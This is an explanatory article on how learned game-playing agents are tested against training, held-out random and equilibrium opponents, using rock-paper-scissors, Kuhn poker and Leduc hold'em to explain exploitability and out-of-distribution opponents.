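# Testing learned game-playing agents against training, held-out and equilibrium opponents

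## Background: games, opponents and what counts as playing well

A learned game-playing agent is a program that learned to play from experience, usually through reinforcement learning. It plays many games and receives a score for each, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make actions that lead to higher scores more likely. In a two-player game, that experience depends heavily on the opponent. An agent trained against a particular set of opponents may have learned to adjust to anyone, or only to beat the players it trained with. Researchers try to tell which by testing it against opponents from its training, opponents kept out of training and opponents that play an equilibrium strategy. These tests rely on a small amount of game theory, which can be explained with rock-paper-scissors and two miniature forms of poker.

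### Games, policies and sessions

In rock-paper-scissors, two players choose at the same time. *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the payoffs below as its opening example. Each payoff goes to the player who picks the row.

| | Opponent: rock | Opponent: paper | Opponent: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
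| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

One player loses whatever the other wins, so the two payoffs in every cell add up to zero. Game theorists call this a zero-sum game.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation a player can observe. In rock-paper-scissors, "always play rock" is a policy, and so is "play each action with probability one third". For testing, an opponent is a policy, regardless of who or what produced it.

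In a single round, a player has no earlier moves to learn from, so researchers usually have the same two players meet many times. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) used matches of 1,000 rounds and a population of 43 programs, most of them entries to competitions held in the early 2000s. Some of these bots ignore earlier moves. One always plays rock, and another plays 20% rock, 20% paper and 60% scissors. Others react, such as CopyBot, which plays whatever would have beaten its opponent's previous move. A session is a run of repeated games against one opponent, during which a player can use what it has seen. In poker, one deal of the cards is a hand, and a session can run to hundreds or thousands of hands (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026, *AlphaExploitem*).

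### A fixed opponent makes a one-player problem

Against the bot that always plays rock, a player only has to find the best of three options. Rock earns 0 every round, paper earns 1 and scissors loses 1. The bot that favours scissors is barely harder. Against it, rock earns an average of 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.4 a round, scissors earns 0 and paper loses 0.4.

The same thing happens in any game once the opponent's policy stays put. He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the reduction out. Let s be the current state of the game, a the agent's action, o the opponent's action and s′ the state that follows. If the opponent picks o with probability σ(o | s), then the chance of moving from s to s′, and the reward for doing so, are averages over what the opponent might do:

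T(s, a, s′) = Σₒ σ(o | s) · T(s, a, o, s′)

R(s, a, s′) = Σₒ σ(o | s) · R(s, a, o, s′)

The opponent no longer appears on the left-hand sides, which leaves a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent acting in a world with fixed rules. Ordinary reinforcement learning applies to it. In poker the opponent's cards are hidden, so the model is a partially observable Markov decision process.

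The reduction still holds against a reactive opponent, provided the state includes whatever the opponent reacts to. CopyBot's next move depends only on the agent's last one, so an agent that cycles through rock, scissors and paper in that order beats it every round after the first. The reduction fails when the opponent's rule changes in ways the state does not include, for example because the opponent is still training. This is the reason He and colleagues give for modelling opponents explicitly.

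If each fixed opponent is a separate task, skill against one may not carry over to another, even when it carries over in the reverse direction. He and colleagues showed this with a simple soccer game on a grid, in which a rule-based opponent played either an attacking or a defensive style. An agent trained only against the defensive style averaged 0.504 points a game against that style and −0.272 against the attacking style. An agent trained only against the attacking style averaged 0.897 against that style and 0.480 against the defensive style, close to the score of the agent trained against the defensive style.

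Some research on learning many tasks includes opponents in the definition of a task. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), which describes agents trained in a simulated 3D world called XLand, a task consists of a world, a game and the policies of the co-players, meaning all the other agents. Changing a co-player can change the best behaviour even if the map and the goal stay the same. For example, a player rewarded for holding either of two spheres should go for the yellow one if its rival is already taking the purple one. *Learning to Play against Any Mixture of Opponents* (2020) also likens playing against different opponents to multi-task learning.

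Generalising to new opponents therefore resembles generalising to new tasks, which reinforcement learning researchers already had a way to measure. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the usual setup for Procgen, a suite of video games whose levels are generated from random seeds. The agent trains on 200 fixed levels of a game and is then tested on the full range of levels. The opponent's policy in a two-player game is like the seed because it stays fixed during a session, may be hidden from the agent, and determines which actions lead to high reward.

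The comparison with video-game levels is limited because nobody designs a level to defeat one particular player. In a zero-sum game, every policy has some opponent against which it does worst, and game theory uses the policy's result against that opponent as a standard of good play.

### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

We write u(π, σ) for the average payoff to an agent playing policy π against an opponent playing σ. A best response to σ is a policy π that maximises u(π, σ), and its average payoff is the ceiling for that opponent. The ceiling is 1 per round against always-rock and 0.4 per round against the bot that favours scissors. An agent that has to work out which opponent it is facing will usually fall somewhat short of the ceiling, because a best response uses the right policy from the first round.

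A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone. In a two-player zero-sum game the pair (π°, σ°) is an equilibrium if, for every other π and σ,

u(π, σ°) ≤ u(π°, σ°) ≤ u(π°, σ).

The middle quantity is the value of the game, V. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, set out the standard result that V is also the most an agent can guarantee itself against the worst possible opponent:

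V = max over π of [ min over σ of u(π, σ) ]

Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that guarantee:

E(π) = V − min over σ of u(π, σ)

Some authors, including Timbers and colleagues, use the word only for the average of this shortfall over both players' policies. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines the single-policy version from the opponent's side, as what a best-responding opponent earns minus what that opponent would earn at equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, this gives the same number as the single-policy definition from the player's side.

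In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy plays each action with probability one third, and the value of the game is 0. Against an opponent that always plays rock, this policy wins, draws and loses equally often, so it earns an average of 0 a round even though the opponent is very easy to beat. Always playing paper earns 1 a round against the same opponent. But it loses every round to an opponent that always plays scissors, so its exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1, the highest possible in this game. The equilibrium policy has an exploitability of 0, but it also earns an average of 0 against every opponent.

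Lanctot and colleagues measured how much an agent scores on average against a population of 43 bots, and how much it loses to the bot that does best against it, over 1,000-round matches. Always-paper averaged −613.5 points a match and lost about 999 to its worst opponent. Uniform random play averaged 0. Greenberg, the bot that won the second competition, averaged 288, and no bot in the population beat it by more than about 4. So an agent can profit from weak players without losing much to others, at least among those 43 bots, though an opponent built specifically to beat Greenberg might do better.

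"Playing well" can mean earning a lot from the opponents one meets or being hard to beat in the worst case. Lanctot and colleagues argue that neither measure is generally sufficient alone. Timbers and colleagues illustrate the weakness of the second with a chess example, in which a strong program that loses to one very clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns.

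### Two small poker games

Poker adds hidden information. Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is about the smallest version that still involves bluffing. The deck has only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts 1 chip in the pot and receives one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player may bet 1 chip or pass.

- After a bet, the second player either calls by matching the chip, and the higher card wins, or folds and loses the pot.
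- After a pass, the second player may also pass, and the higher card wins. If the second player bets instead, the first player must call or fold.

The winner gains 2 chips from the loser if someone called a bet and 1 chip otherwise. The game needs only two actions, bet and pass, because calling means putting in a chip and folding means declining to. A policy for both seats fits in a table of twelve probabilities, one for each of the three cards in each of four betting situations. Murgoci and colleagues specify their Kuhn opponents in this form.

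At equilibrium the second player always bets or calls with the king, calls a bet with the queen one time in three, and after a pass bluffs with the jack one time in three. If the first player passes with the queen and then faces a bet, the bettor therefore has the king three times in four and the jack one time in four. Calling loses 2 × ¾ − 2 × ¼ = 1 chip on average, the same as folding, so the first player cannot gain by choosing one over the other. The first player has many equilibrium policies, all of which lose 1/18 of a chip a hand on average, so the value of the game is −1/18 for the first player and +1/18 for the second.

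One of the training opponents that Murgoci and colleagues use never bets and never calls. Betting every hand against it wins 1 chip a hand. The equilibrium policy wins only 2/9 of a chip a hand in the second seat, because it bluffs with the jack one time in three and otherwise lets the better card win. That is still more than the game's value, so equilibrium play gains from bad opponents in poker, unlike in rock-paper-scissors.

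Betting every hand is also exploitable. If the first player does this, the second player should call with the king and win 2, call with the queen and break even on average, and fold the jack and lose 1. The second player then averages (2 + 0 − 1)/3 = 1/3 of a chip a hand, compared with 1/18 in equilibrium. The difference, 5/18, is the exploitability of always betting from the first seat.

Leduc hold'em extends Kuhn poker to six cards and a second round of betting. Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012) constructed it in *Bayes' Bluff* as a version of Texas hold'em small enough to analyse. The deck has two suits of three cards each. Each player puts in 1 chip, receives one private card and bets. The dealer then turns up one shared card, and the players bet again. Bets are 2 chips in the first round and 4 in the second, with at most two bets or raises per round. A private card that pairs with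 the shared card beats any unpaired hand. Researchers favour Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em because a computer can calculate their equilibria and best responses exactly, which is far harder for Texas hold'em, with its roughly 10¹⁸ states.

### Changing play without changing parameters

Before testing, researchers normally freeze an agent's parameters, the numbers that determine how its neural network turns inputs into actions. A frozen agent can still play differently against different opponents if its input includes the history of the session. One old rock-paper-scissors bot does this with fixed code and no learning algorithm. It plays whatever beats its opponent's most frequent choice so far, so it settles on paper against an opponent that always plays rock, and on rock against one that always plays scissors.

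Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write such a policy as π_θ(a | o, C), where o is the current observation, C is the context, such as the record of earlier rounds, and the parameters θ stay fixed throughout. They count this as in-context reinforcement learning only if the context carries evidence that the agent uses to improve its later decisions. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a common hypothesis that the trained network internally runs some reinforcement learning algorithm each time it processes the history.

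Southey and colleagues built a poker player that makes this inference explicitly. It starts with a prior, a probability for each policy the opponent might have, updates it by Bayes' rule after each hand, and chooses a response to the updated probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose the opponent is equally likely to be the bot that plays scissors 60% of the time or a second bot that plays rock 60% of the time, and each bot splits its remaining plays evenly between the other two moves. Rock is the best opening move, worth 0.2 on average. If the opponent plays rock, the odds become 3 to 1 in favour of the second bot, because it was three times as likely to play rock, and paper becomes the best move.

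The same toy agent loses every round to an opponent that always plays paper, which is not one of its two candidates. Both candidates play paper 20% of the time, so seeing paper never shifts the odds between them, and the agent keeps playing rock. It uses the history correctly and adapts well, but only to the two opponents it considers possible.

Learned agents have no such list, so training has to supply whatever they use instead. Li and colleagues ran a reinforcement learning algorithm against many opponents, recorded how its play improved against each, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on those records so that it would reproduce the improvement within a session. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained an agent directly on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, which is not zero-sum,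 against opponents with randomly drawn policies. Each opponent was defined by five probabilities, and the agent was not told which one it faced. When tested against particular fixed strategies, it moved to the best response within a 100-round session.

A good result of this kind has several possible explanations, which differ in what the agent has learned. The agent may have found one fixed way of playing that happens to suit most of the test opponents. It may use the opening rounds to recognise an opponent from training and then play a counter it already had, as the toy agent does when it chooses between its two candidates. Or it may be able to work out a good response to a policy unlike any it has met.

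## Three groups of test opponents: training, random and equilibrium

A good score against one kind of opponent is consistent with all three of these explanations, so researchers test an agent against several kinds. In 2024, Li and colleagues tested an agent called In-Context Exploiter against about 30 opponents from its training set, 20 randomly sampled opponents and an opponent playing an approximate equilibrium. Newer agents have followed, including Murgoci and colleagues' AlphaExploitem in 2026, but the test's logic and weaknesses are easiest to see in the 2024 version.

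An earlier experiment in Leduc hold'em shows how misleading it can be to test against only one group of opponents. In *L2E*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) compared several methods of adapting to a new opponent, most of which made three small updates to a network's parameters. The average returns below are for their own method, L2E, and for MAML, a general technique for training networks to adapt quickly from a little new data.

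| Method | Random opponent | Always calls | Plays by hand strength | Approximate equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L2E** | 0.42 | 1.34 | 0.38 | −0.03 |
| **MAML** | 1.27 | −0.23 | −1.42 | −0.77 |

MAML does three times as well as L2E against the random opponent but loses to the other three. Its training opponents were either specified by hand or randomly generated, so the random opponent was probably the most familiar of the four. L2E trained against opponents that an algorithm had generated to be hard to exploit and different from one another.

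### How In-Context Exploiter learns

Li and colleagues wanted a single network that, with its parameters frozen, could play from any seat in a game and exploit any opponent. Its training opponents came from two sources.

Li and colleagues generated some of these opponents by assigning random action probabilities at each of their information sets. An information set is a decision point as the player sees it, such as holding the queen in Kuhn poker and facing a bet. An opponent in the second seat of Kuhn poker has six information sets, so six random numbers define it. Because each number is chosen separately, such an opponent has no consistent style, and how often it calls with a king does not help predict how often it bets with one.

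The other opponents came from counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), an algorithm that finds an approximate equilibrium by playing a game against itself over many iterations. After each iteration, CFR calculates how much more each action would have earned than the current policy did. It adds up these differences and shifts probability towards the actions with the largest positive totals.

Li and colleagues built a series of opponents, running from random play to something close to equilibrium play, by saving the average of the standard algorithm's policies so far at every iteration. In two-player zero-sum games, these average policies converge to an equilibrium. For example, when the second player in Kuhn poker holds the king and faces a bet, the algorithm starts by calling and folding equally often. Calling wins 2 chips and folding loses 1, so from the second iteration onwards it always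 calls. The average policy then calls with probability 0.5 after one iteration, 0.75 after two and 0.995 after a hundred.

Each opponent then became a separate one-player problem. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to beat that opponent, and Li and colleagues kept the whole record of information sets, actions and rewards, from the first clumsy games to the later good ones. They trained the transformer to predict PPO's next action from everything that had come before, by minimising

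L(θ) = −Σᵢ Σₜ log M_θ(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, Iₜ).

Here i runs over the opponents and t over the steps of each record. Iₜ is the current information set, aₜ is the action PPO took, hₜ₋₁ is the record up to that point, and M_θ is the probability that the transformer gives to the action. PPO's play kept improving, so to predict its actions well, the transformer has to use the record to infer how the opponent plays and how far PPO had got. Laskin and colleagues introduced this technique, called algorithm distillation, in 2022. During a test, the transformer's own games replace PPO's record, and if training has worked, the transformer's play improves in a similar way.

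The order of training also mattered. Li and colleagues placed opponents close to equilibrium last, treating them as the hardest because they leave little to exploit. They kept the CFR opponents in order of iteration and inserted random opponents at regular intervals. They did not rank the random ones, because most were easy and measuring each one's distance from equilibrium would have taken too long. To prevent forgetting, they returned to an earlier opponent 10% of the time in Kuhn poker and 30% of the time in the other games. In two-player Kuhn poker, a network trained without this curriculum still improved during a session but scored lower against both training and random opponents.

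### The tests and their results

Li and colleagues used two-player and three-player versions of Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em and Goofspiel. In Goofspiel, players bid for a series of prizes by spending cards from identical hands, which had five cards each in this study.

In-Context Exploiter was compared with a best response, an equilibrium policy, and PPO trained from scratch against each test opponent over a limited number of games.

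| Test group | Two-player games | Three-player games |
|---|---|---|
| **Training opponents (about 30)** | Beat the equilibrium policy and PPO, and came close to the best response in Kuhn poker | Beat the equilibrium policy and PPO in all three games, but stayed below the best response |
| **Random opponents (20)** | Beat the equilibrium policy and PPO, though PPO drew level in simpler cases | Similar, though PPO drew level in Goofspiel after 500 interactions |
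| **Approximate equilibrium** | About level with the equilibrium policy and the best response | Matched or beat the equilibrium policy only in Kuhn poker, but beat PPO in the other two games |

Li and colleagues attribute the weaker three-player results in the bottom row to the difficulty of exploiting two cautious opponents at once. They plot their results as curves without a table of scores, so the size of any generalisation gap is unclear.

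In two-player Leduc hold'em, Li and colleagues added a fourth comparison, a network that trained on the same opponents and then updated its parameters during each test. It did worse than In-Context Exploiter against both training and random opponents. Against random opponents it also did worse than PPO trained from scratch, so its experience with other opponents had slowed it down. They suggest that its training could not cover enough of the possible opponents, and that learning to play both seats of a zero-sum game may have pulled the network in opposite directions.

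Varying how much of the record the transformer could see made little difference in Kuhn poker, but a longer record helped in three-player Goofspiel. This is some evidence that the network uses what happened earlier in the session, at least in the larger game.

### Overlap between the test groups and training

Li and colleagues call their first group "in-distribution", a term that would also cover new opponents from the training sources, but the network had trained on all of the roughly 30 opponents in the group. It could do well against them by recognising each one and reproducing the end of the matching PPO record, so a high score shows little more than that training worked. The test includes no new opponents from CFR, such as ones from a run with different settings, so it cannot show whether the network learned to handle CFR opponents in general or only the ones it trained on.

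The 20 random opponents are held-out opponents from a source also used in training, since part of the training set was randomly generated too. The paper calls them "out-of-distribution", but that term applies only to opponents from a different source. They are still new, because the action probabilities can take any value and an exact copy of a training opponent is very unlikely. A network that had memorised a separate counter to each training opponent would need some way to choose among those counters or combine them. The result is therefore evidence of generalisation, but only to more opponents of a kind the network had already trained against.

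The random group is also easier than the training group, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Kuhn poker gives a sense of how large the difference can be. Suppose the second player chooses between its two actions with equal probability at every decision, as CFR does in its first iteration. The first player's best response is to bet every hand, which earns

- 1.5 chips on average with the king,
- 0.5 with the queen, and
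- −0.5 with the jack,

or 0.5 chips a hand overall. Against an equilibrium opponent, the most the first player can earn is −1/18. The CFR opponents in the training set cover this whole range, while the random group has few opponents near the bottom of it. An agent could therefore earn more from unfamiliar random opponents than from its own training opponents even if it played less well against them.

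Outscoring the equilibrium policy is also easy in this group, since an agent that has learned only to bet, whatever its opponent does, can do it. Against the same half-and-half opponent, the first player's equilibrium policies earn between 1/18 and 1/6 of a chip a hand, while betting every hand earns at least three times as much. Betting every hand still earns 0.5 chips on average if a random opponent's probabilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

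In-Context Exploiter's scores rose during a session, as they would with adaptation but not with a fixed policy. However, this does not prove that the opponent's behaviour caused the rise. Every PPO record begins with poor play and ends with good play, so a transformer trained on these records could learn to move from random play to frequent betting during a session, regardless of the opponent.

The equilibrium test overlaps with training in another way. CFR's average policies converge to an equilibrium, so the last opponents in the curriculum play almost as an equilibrium opponent would. They may still differ from the test opponent, because some games have many equilibria, as Kuhn poker does for the first player. Even so, the network had trained against dozens of near-equilibrium policies, so it was already familiar with this kind of opponent. The network matched a best response, but that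 doesn't mean it "exploited" the equilibrium opponent, as Li and colleagues put it, because in a two-player zero-sum game no player can earn more than the game's value against an equilibrium strategy.

Similar overlaps occur in newer work. In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) tested a transformer in Leduc hold'em against 12 held-out opponents and an equilibrium policy. They made each of the 12 by tilting the equilibrium policy's probabilities towards a style, such as raising or folding too often. The 50 training opponents came from the same procedure with different random seeds, so the 12 are same-source held-out opponents. The equilibrium policy was the opponent in a tenth of the training data, and the network started out as an imitation of it. Despite this familiarity, the network lost 0.086 big blinds a hand to the equilibrium policy (a big blind is a standard unit of betting),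 whereas the equilibrium policy lost 0.037 when it played the same deals against itself.

Murgoci and colleagues object to the choice of opponents in In-Context Exploiter for a different reason. They report that unnamed critics say its training and tests do not ensure enough variety among weak opponents and leave out the flawed but purposeful styles of human players. The descriptions of the two opponent sources support this criticism. Neither a random policy, which has no purpose, nor a CFR policy, which is an intermediate step towards equilibrium, resembles a cautious player who folds too much in every situation.

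In Li and colleagues' tests, one frozen In-Context Exploiter network played every seat in several small games and did well against the policies it had trained on and against new random ones. In two-player games it also lost little to near-equilibrium opponents. These results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that it can exploit "any unknown opponent". They don't show how it would do against a new source of opponents. Li and colleagues also tested only static opponents and left those that change their play during a session to future work.

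### An older argument for three separate standards

The idea of judging a learner on three counts goes back to the mid-2000s. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, argued that earlier standards put too much weight on how an algorithm plays, for instance on whether its policy settles down, and too little on what it earns. They proposed three minimum payoffs for an algorithm that plays the same game many times and knows the rules and payoffs:

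- Targeted optimality: against any opponent in a class chosen in advance, the average payoff is at least V_BR − ε, where V_BR is what a best response to that opponent earns.
- Compatibility: against a copy of itself, the average payoff is at least V_selfPlay − ε. To find V_selfPlay, discard every Nash equilibrium that another one improves on for some player without harming anyone, and take the player's lowest payoff among the rest.
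- Safety: against any opponent at all, the average payoff is at least V_security − ε, where V_security is the most that a player can guarantee itself. In a two-player zero-sum game, this is the value of the game.

The algorithm may fall short by a small margin ε, and it may fail altogether with a small probability δ. The guarantees apply only after a certain number of rounds, so the algorithm has time to learn. For Powers and Shoham's algorithm, this number grows in proportion to (b/ε)³/δ, where b is the largest difference between any two payoffs in the game. Halving ε therefore requires eight times as many rounds.

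Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, explain why a learning algorithm has to meet more than one standard. No algorithm can learn to play well against arbitrarily complicated opponents, so a designer has to guess which kinds it will meet and optimise for those. The guess may be wrong, so the algorithm also needs protection against all other opponents. If other players use the same algorithm, the copies should be able to coordinate when that benefits them.

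Targeted optimality comes closest to what the training group is meant to measure, but it applies to every member of the chosen class, including opponents the algorithm has never played. If the class is "all policies with random action probabilities", In-Context Exploiter's 20 new random opponents test it better than the training opponents do, because they are a sample from the class that the network could not have memorised. The results are still not a guarantee, since a good average over 20 opponents can include a bad result against one of them.

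Doing well against the equilibrium group does not show that an agent is safe, because a player can earn the value of the game against an equilibrium opponent and still be very easy to beat, like the always-paper player in rock-paper-scissors. Testing safety requires an opponent that looks for the agent's weaknesses. Powers and Shoham's algorithm switches for a while to a policy that guarantees the security level whenever its average payoff drops too far below that level. In-Context Exploiter has no such fallback, and Li and colleagues name safe play against changing opponents as a problem for new methods to solve.

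None of the three test groups measures compatibility, which is how well an agent does against a copy of itself. This omission matters little in a two-player zero-sum game, because the two copies' average payoff is always zero. Self-play becomes informative in games where both players can gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two copies that cooperate earn 3 points each a round, while two that defect earn 1 each.

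The choice of target class matters as much as the number of standards. Powers and Shoham first proved their guarantees for stationary opponents, which draw each action from the same distribution whatever has happened before. In-Context Exploiter's opponents are the poker equivalent, because they respond to bets within a hand but do not change their policy from one hand to the next. Powers and Shoham's follow-up, *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, extended the target class to opponents whose play depends on the last k rounds. One of these is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma and then copies the other player's previous move. A learner that assumes its opponent is stationary will always defect, so it ends up earning 1 point a round against tit-for-tat, when constant cooperation would earn 3.

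The best achievable payoff is harder to define against opponents with memory. Suppose that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma the opponent either always cooperates or cooperates until the other player first defects, then defects forever. The best response to the first is to defect every round, and the best response to the second in a long game is to keep cooperating. The learner can find out which one it faces only by defecting, but if it faces the second, the opponent will never cooperate again. Powers and Shoham propose either excluding such opponents or lowering the target to the best payoff still available after the learner has explored. Exploration time also grows exponentially with the opponent's memory length k, because the learner has to see how the opponent behaves after each possible recent history.

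Powers and Shoham included random opponents in their first set of experiments, a tournament over many types of game with matches of 200,000 rounds. The players were adaptive learners and four fixed strategies, including one that picked a random distribution over actions and one that played for the highest guaranteed payoff. All the adaptive learners did about equally well against the four fixed strategies. Fixed opponents separated players that could learn from those that could not, but differences among the learners appeared only when they played opponents that were also adapting.

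## When an unseen opponent is out of distribution

In-Context Exploiter's random opponents were new to it but came from a source it had trained on. To distinguish such opponents from out-of-distribution ones, researchers have to specify what the distribution is over.

### A distribution over policies

An opponent is a policy, so a source of opponents is a probability distribution over policies. Suppose researchers draw n training opponents σ₁, …, σₙ from a source D. Any further draw from D is a same-source held-out opponent, while a draw from some other source, D′, is out of distribution. Let an agent's shortfall against an opponent be the best-response payoff minus what the agent earns. When the agent moves from its training opponents to opponents from D′, the change in its average shortfall has two parts:

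avg(D′) − avg(σ₁, …, σₙ) = [avg(D) − avg(σ₁, …, σₙ)] + [avg(D′) − avg(D)]

The left bracket arises because the agent trained against only a sample of opponents from D, and a larger sample usually shrinks it. The right bracket comes from the change of source from D to D′, so training against more opponents from D may not reduce it. A test that uses only training opponents and opponents from D′ measures the sum of the two brackets but can't show how much each contributes.

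An opponent can be out of distribution even if the training source could produce it, because the source may produce opponents like it too rarely. Suppose a procedure generates second-seat opponents in Kuhn poker by drawing each of their six betting and calling probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1. It could produce an opponent that almost never bets or calls, but the chance that all six probabilities fall below 0.1 is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. An agent trained on a few thousand opponents from this procedure has almost certainly never met one that timid.

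Whether an opponent is out of distribution also depends on how precisely one describes the source of the training opponents. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes hand-written partners for Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver dishes together. One partner program has a setting for how urgently it fetches plates, which researchers can restrict to 0–0.6 in training and 0.6–1 in testing. A partner with an urgency of 0.8 then comes from the same program as the training partners but has zero probability under the training distribution. It is out of distribution if the source is the program with its permitted settings, and in distribution if the source is the program alone. Researchers can use either description as long as they state which one they mean.

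The distribution of histories an agent observes can shift even when the opponent's policy is one from training. In *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026), a classifier learns from records of games between fixed pairs of policies to recognise how many steps ahead an adversary reasons. In use, the classifier's guesses determine which policy the agent plays next, so neither the agent's play nor the adversary's reaction looks like the play of a fixed pair. The classifier may therefore do worse than in training even if it meets no new adversaries.

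### Degrees of novelty

The least novel test is a new game against a training opponent, as with In-Context Exploiter's training group. The agent faces the same policy with different cards or starting positions. A new opponent from the same source, such as a member of In-Context Exploiter's random group, also has a new policy, but the agent has had a chance to learn about policies of that kind.

Researchers can also perturb a training opponent by changing one feature and keeping the rest. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this in SMAX, a simplified battle game modelled on StarCraft. Six settings, including whether the enemy shoots, where it moves and at what distance it operates, define 189 possible enemy scripts. The smallest experiment trains on three scripts and tests on three others. Two of the test scripts differ from a training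 script in a single setting. For example, one picks targets at random instead of picking the closest. The paper notes that its split does not guarantee a minimum difference between training and test scripts. A perturbed opponent can be less novel than a fresh draw from the training source, so the degrees of novelty do not form a strict order.

An opponent from a different source is usually further from the training distribution than a held-out opponent from the same source. Jing and colleagues trained their agents with partners produced by reinforcement learning and tested them with hand-written ones, which they regard as a more severe shift than testing with held-out learned partners. But opponents from different sources can still have the same policy. A hand-written bot that always plays rock is the same opponent as a neural network that has learned to always play rock.

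Opponents of a different kind are the furthest out of distribution. All the sources of opponents so far produce policies that stay fixed for a whole session, whereas people change how they play. Shih, Ermon and Sadigh (2022), in *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games*, treat human partners as players whose strategy drifts and who respond to what the agent does. They also tested agents in Overcooked with stand-ins trained to imitate recordings of human players. The stand-ins struggled in situations the recordings did not cover, which came up often, so testing with an imitation of a person is not equivalent to testing with a person. A language model playing from written instructions is another kind of opponent, since its policy can change with the wording of the instructions. Other opponents learn during play. Jing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Open-Ended Learning Framework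 for Opponent Modeling*, generate a growing variety of training opponents, but each one is fixed, and the researchers expect agents trained this way to have trouble with opponents that keep learning.

### Agents and interactions as a graph

An earlier scheme sorts tests by who has played whom. Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Generalization in Multiagent Systems using Agent-Interaction Graphs*, draw each agent as a point and connect two agents with a line if the training data include games between them. In their example, the training data cover five agents. Alice has played Emily, Bob has played Gimli, and Emily, Gimli and Faramir have all played one another. They define three levels of generalisation for a model that learns from these games:

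- Weak generalisation concerns another game between Alice and Emily, who have already met.
- Intermediate generalisation concerns a game between Alice and Bob. Both appear in the training data but have never met, although Emily and Gimli link them indirectly.
- Strong generalisation concerns two newcomers, Charlie and Davis. The model sees a few games between Charlie and Alice and between Davis and Bob, and then has to deal with a game between Charlie and Davis.

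Weak generalisation corresponds to new games against a training opponent. Intermediate generalisation arises when a model learns from other players' games. It adds novelty beyond weak generalisation because a new pairing can lead both players into situations that neither has reached before. It has no equivalent in a test like Li and colleagues', where the agent under test has already played every training opponent. Strong generalisation covers all the remaining degrees of novelty, since a perturbed copy of Bob, a fresh draw from Bob's source and a human are all new points on the graph.

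Grover and colleagues applied the scheme in a longer paper, *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems* (2018), but renamed intermediate generalisation "weak" and left out the case of new games between familiar pairs. They trained 25 simulated four-legged wrestlers with PPO, some through self-play and some in pairs, and recorded 10 matches for every pairing. A network then learned to summarise a wrestler's behaviour as a list of numbers, and a classifier used two wrestlers' summaries to predict a win, loss or draw between them.

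To test new pairings of familiar wrestlers, they trained on about 60% of the pairings and divided the rest between validation and testing. To test new wrestlers, they used 15 for training, 5 for validation and 5 for testing. Accuracy for three versions of the network was 0.71, 0.67 and 0.73 on new pairings, and 0.60, 0.56 and 0.56 on new wrestlers. Accuracy dropped by these 11 to 17 percentage points even though all 25 wrestlers came from similar training runs, so even the test of "strong" generalisation used opponents from the same source. Five test wrestlers form only ten pairings, so the figures for new wrestlers come from about 100 matches.

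How much a new agent differs from the old ones also depends on the game. Grover and colleagues measured how well the summaries distinguished agents by dividing the average distance between summaries of the same agent by the average distance between summaries of different agents. Agents are easy to tell apart when this ratio is near 0 and hard to tell apart when it is near 1. For the wrestlers, the ratio stayed between 0.21 and 0.27 for both familiar and new agents. In a second game, a speaker sends a coded message that guides a listener to a landmark, and each listener had trained with only two speakers. There the ratio rose from 0.50–0.58 for familiar listeners to 0.82–0.86 for new ones.

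### Cases that strain the definition

Two different programs may behave identically in every situation that play reaches. *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (2014) studies an agent that plans using several candidate models of another agent, and shows that the planner loses nothing by grouping models that behave identically. For testing, such programs are a single opponent, however different their code. But the situations that play reaches depend on the agent under test, so two programs can be equivalent opponents for one agent and different opponents for another. Against an agent that always plays rock, CopyBot, which counters its opponent's previous move, plays paper every time after the first round, just like a bot that always plays paper. If the agent switches to scissors, the paper bot loses every round from then on, while CopyBot loses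 once and then plays rock.

The same 2014 paper also defines a looser grouping, action equivalence, for models that choose the same action at one time step but may differ at others. This grouping is enough to choose a reply at that step, but not to treat two opponents as the same for a whole session.

Opponents can also behave differently and still have the same best response. *Who Needs to Know?* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2023) defines two policies as strategically equivalent if they have the same set of best responses. In its example, one player picks A or B and a partner picks C, D or E. Both players score 1 if A meets C or E, or if B meets D, and 0 otherwise. A partner that always picks C and one that always picks E never act alike, but A is the best response to both. A is also the best response to any partner that picks D less than half the time, so the other player needs the same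 knowledge to respond to infinitely many different policies.

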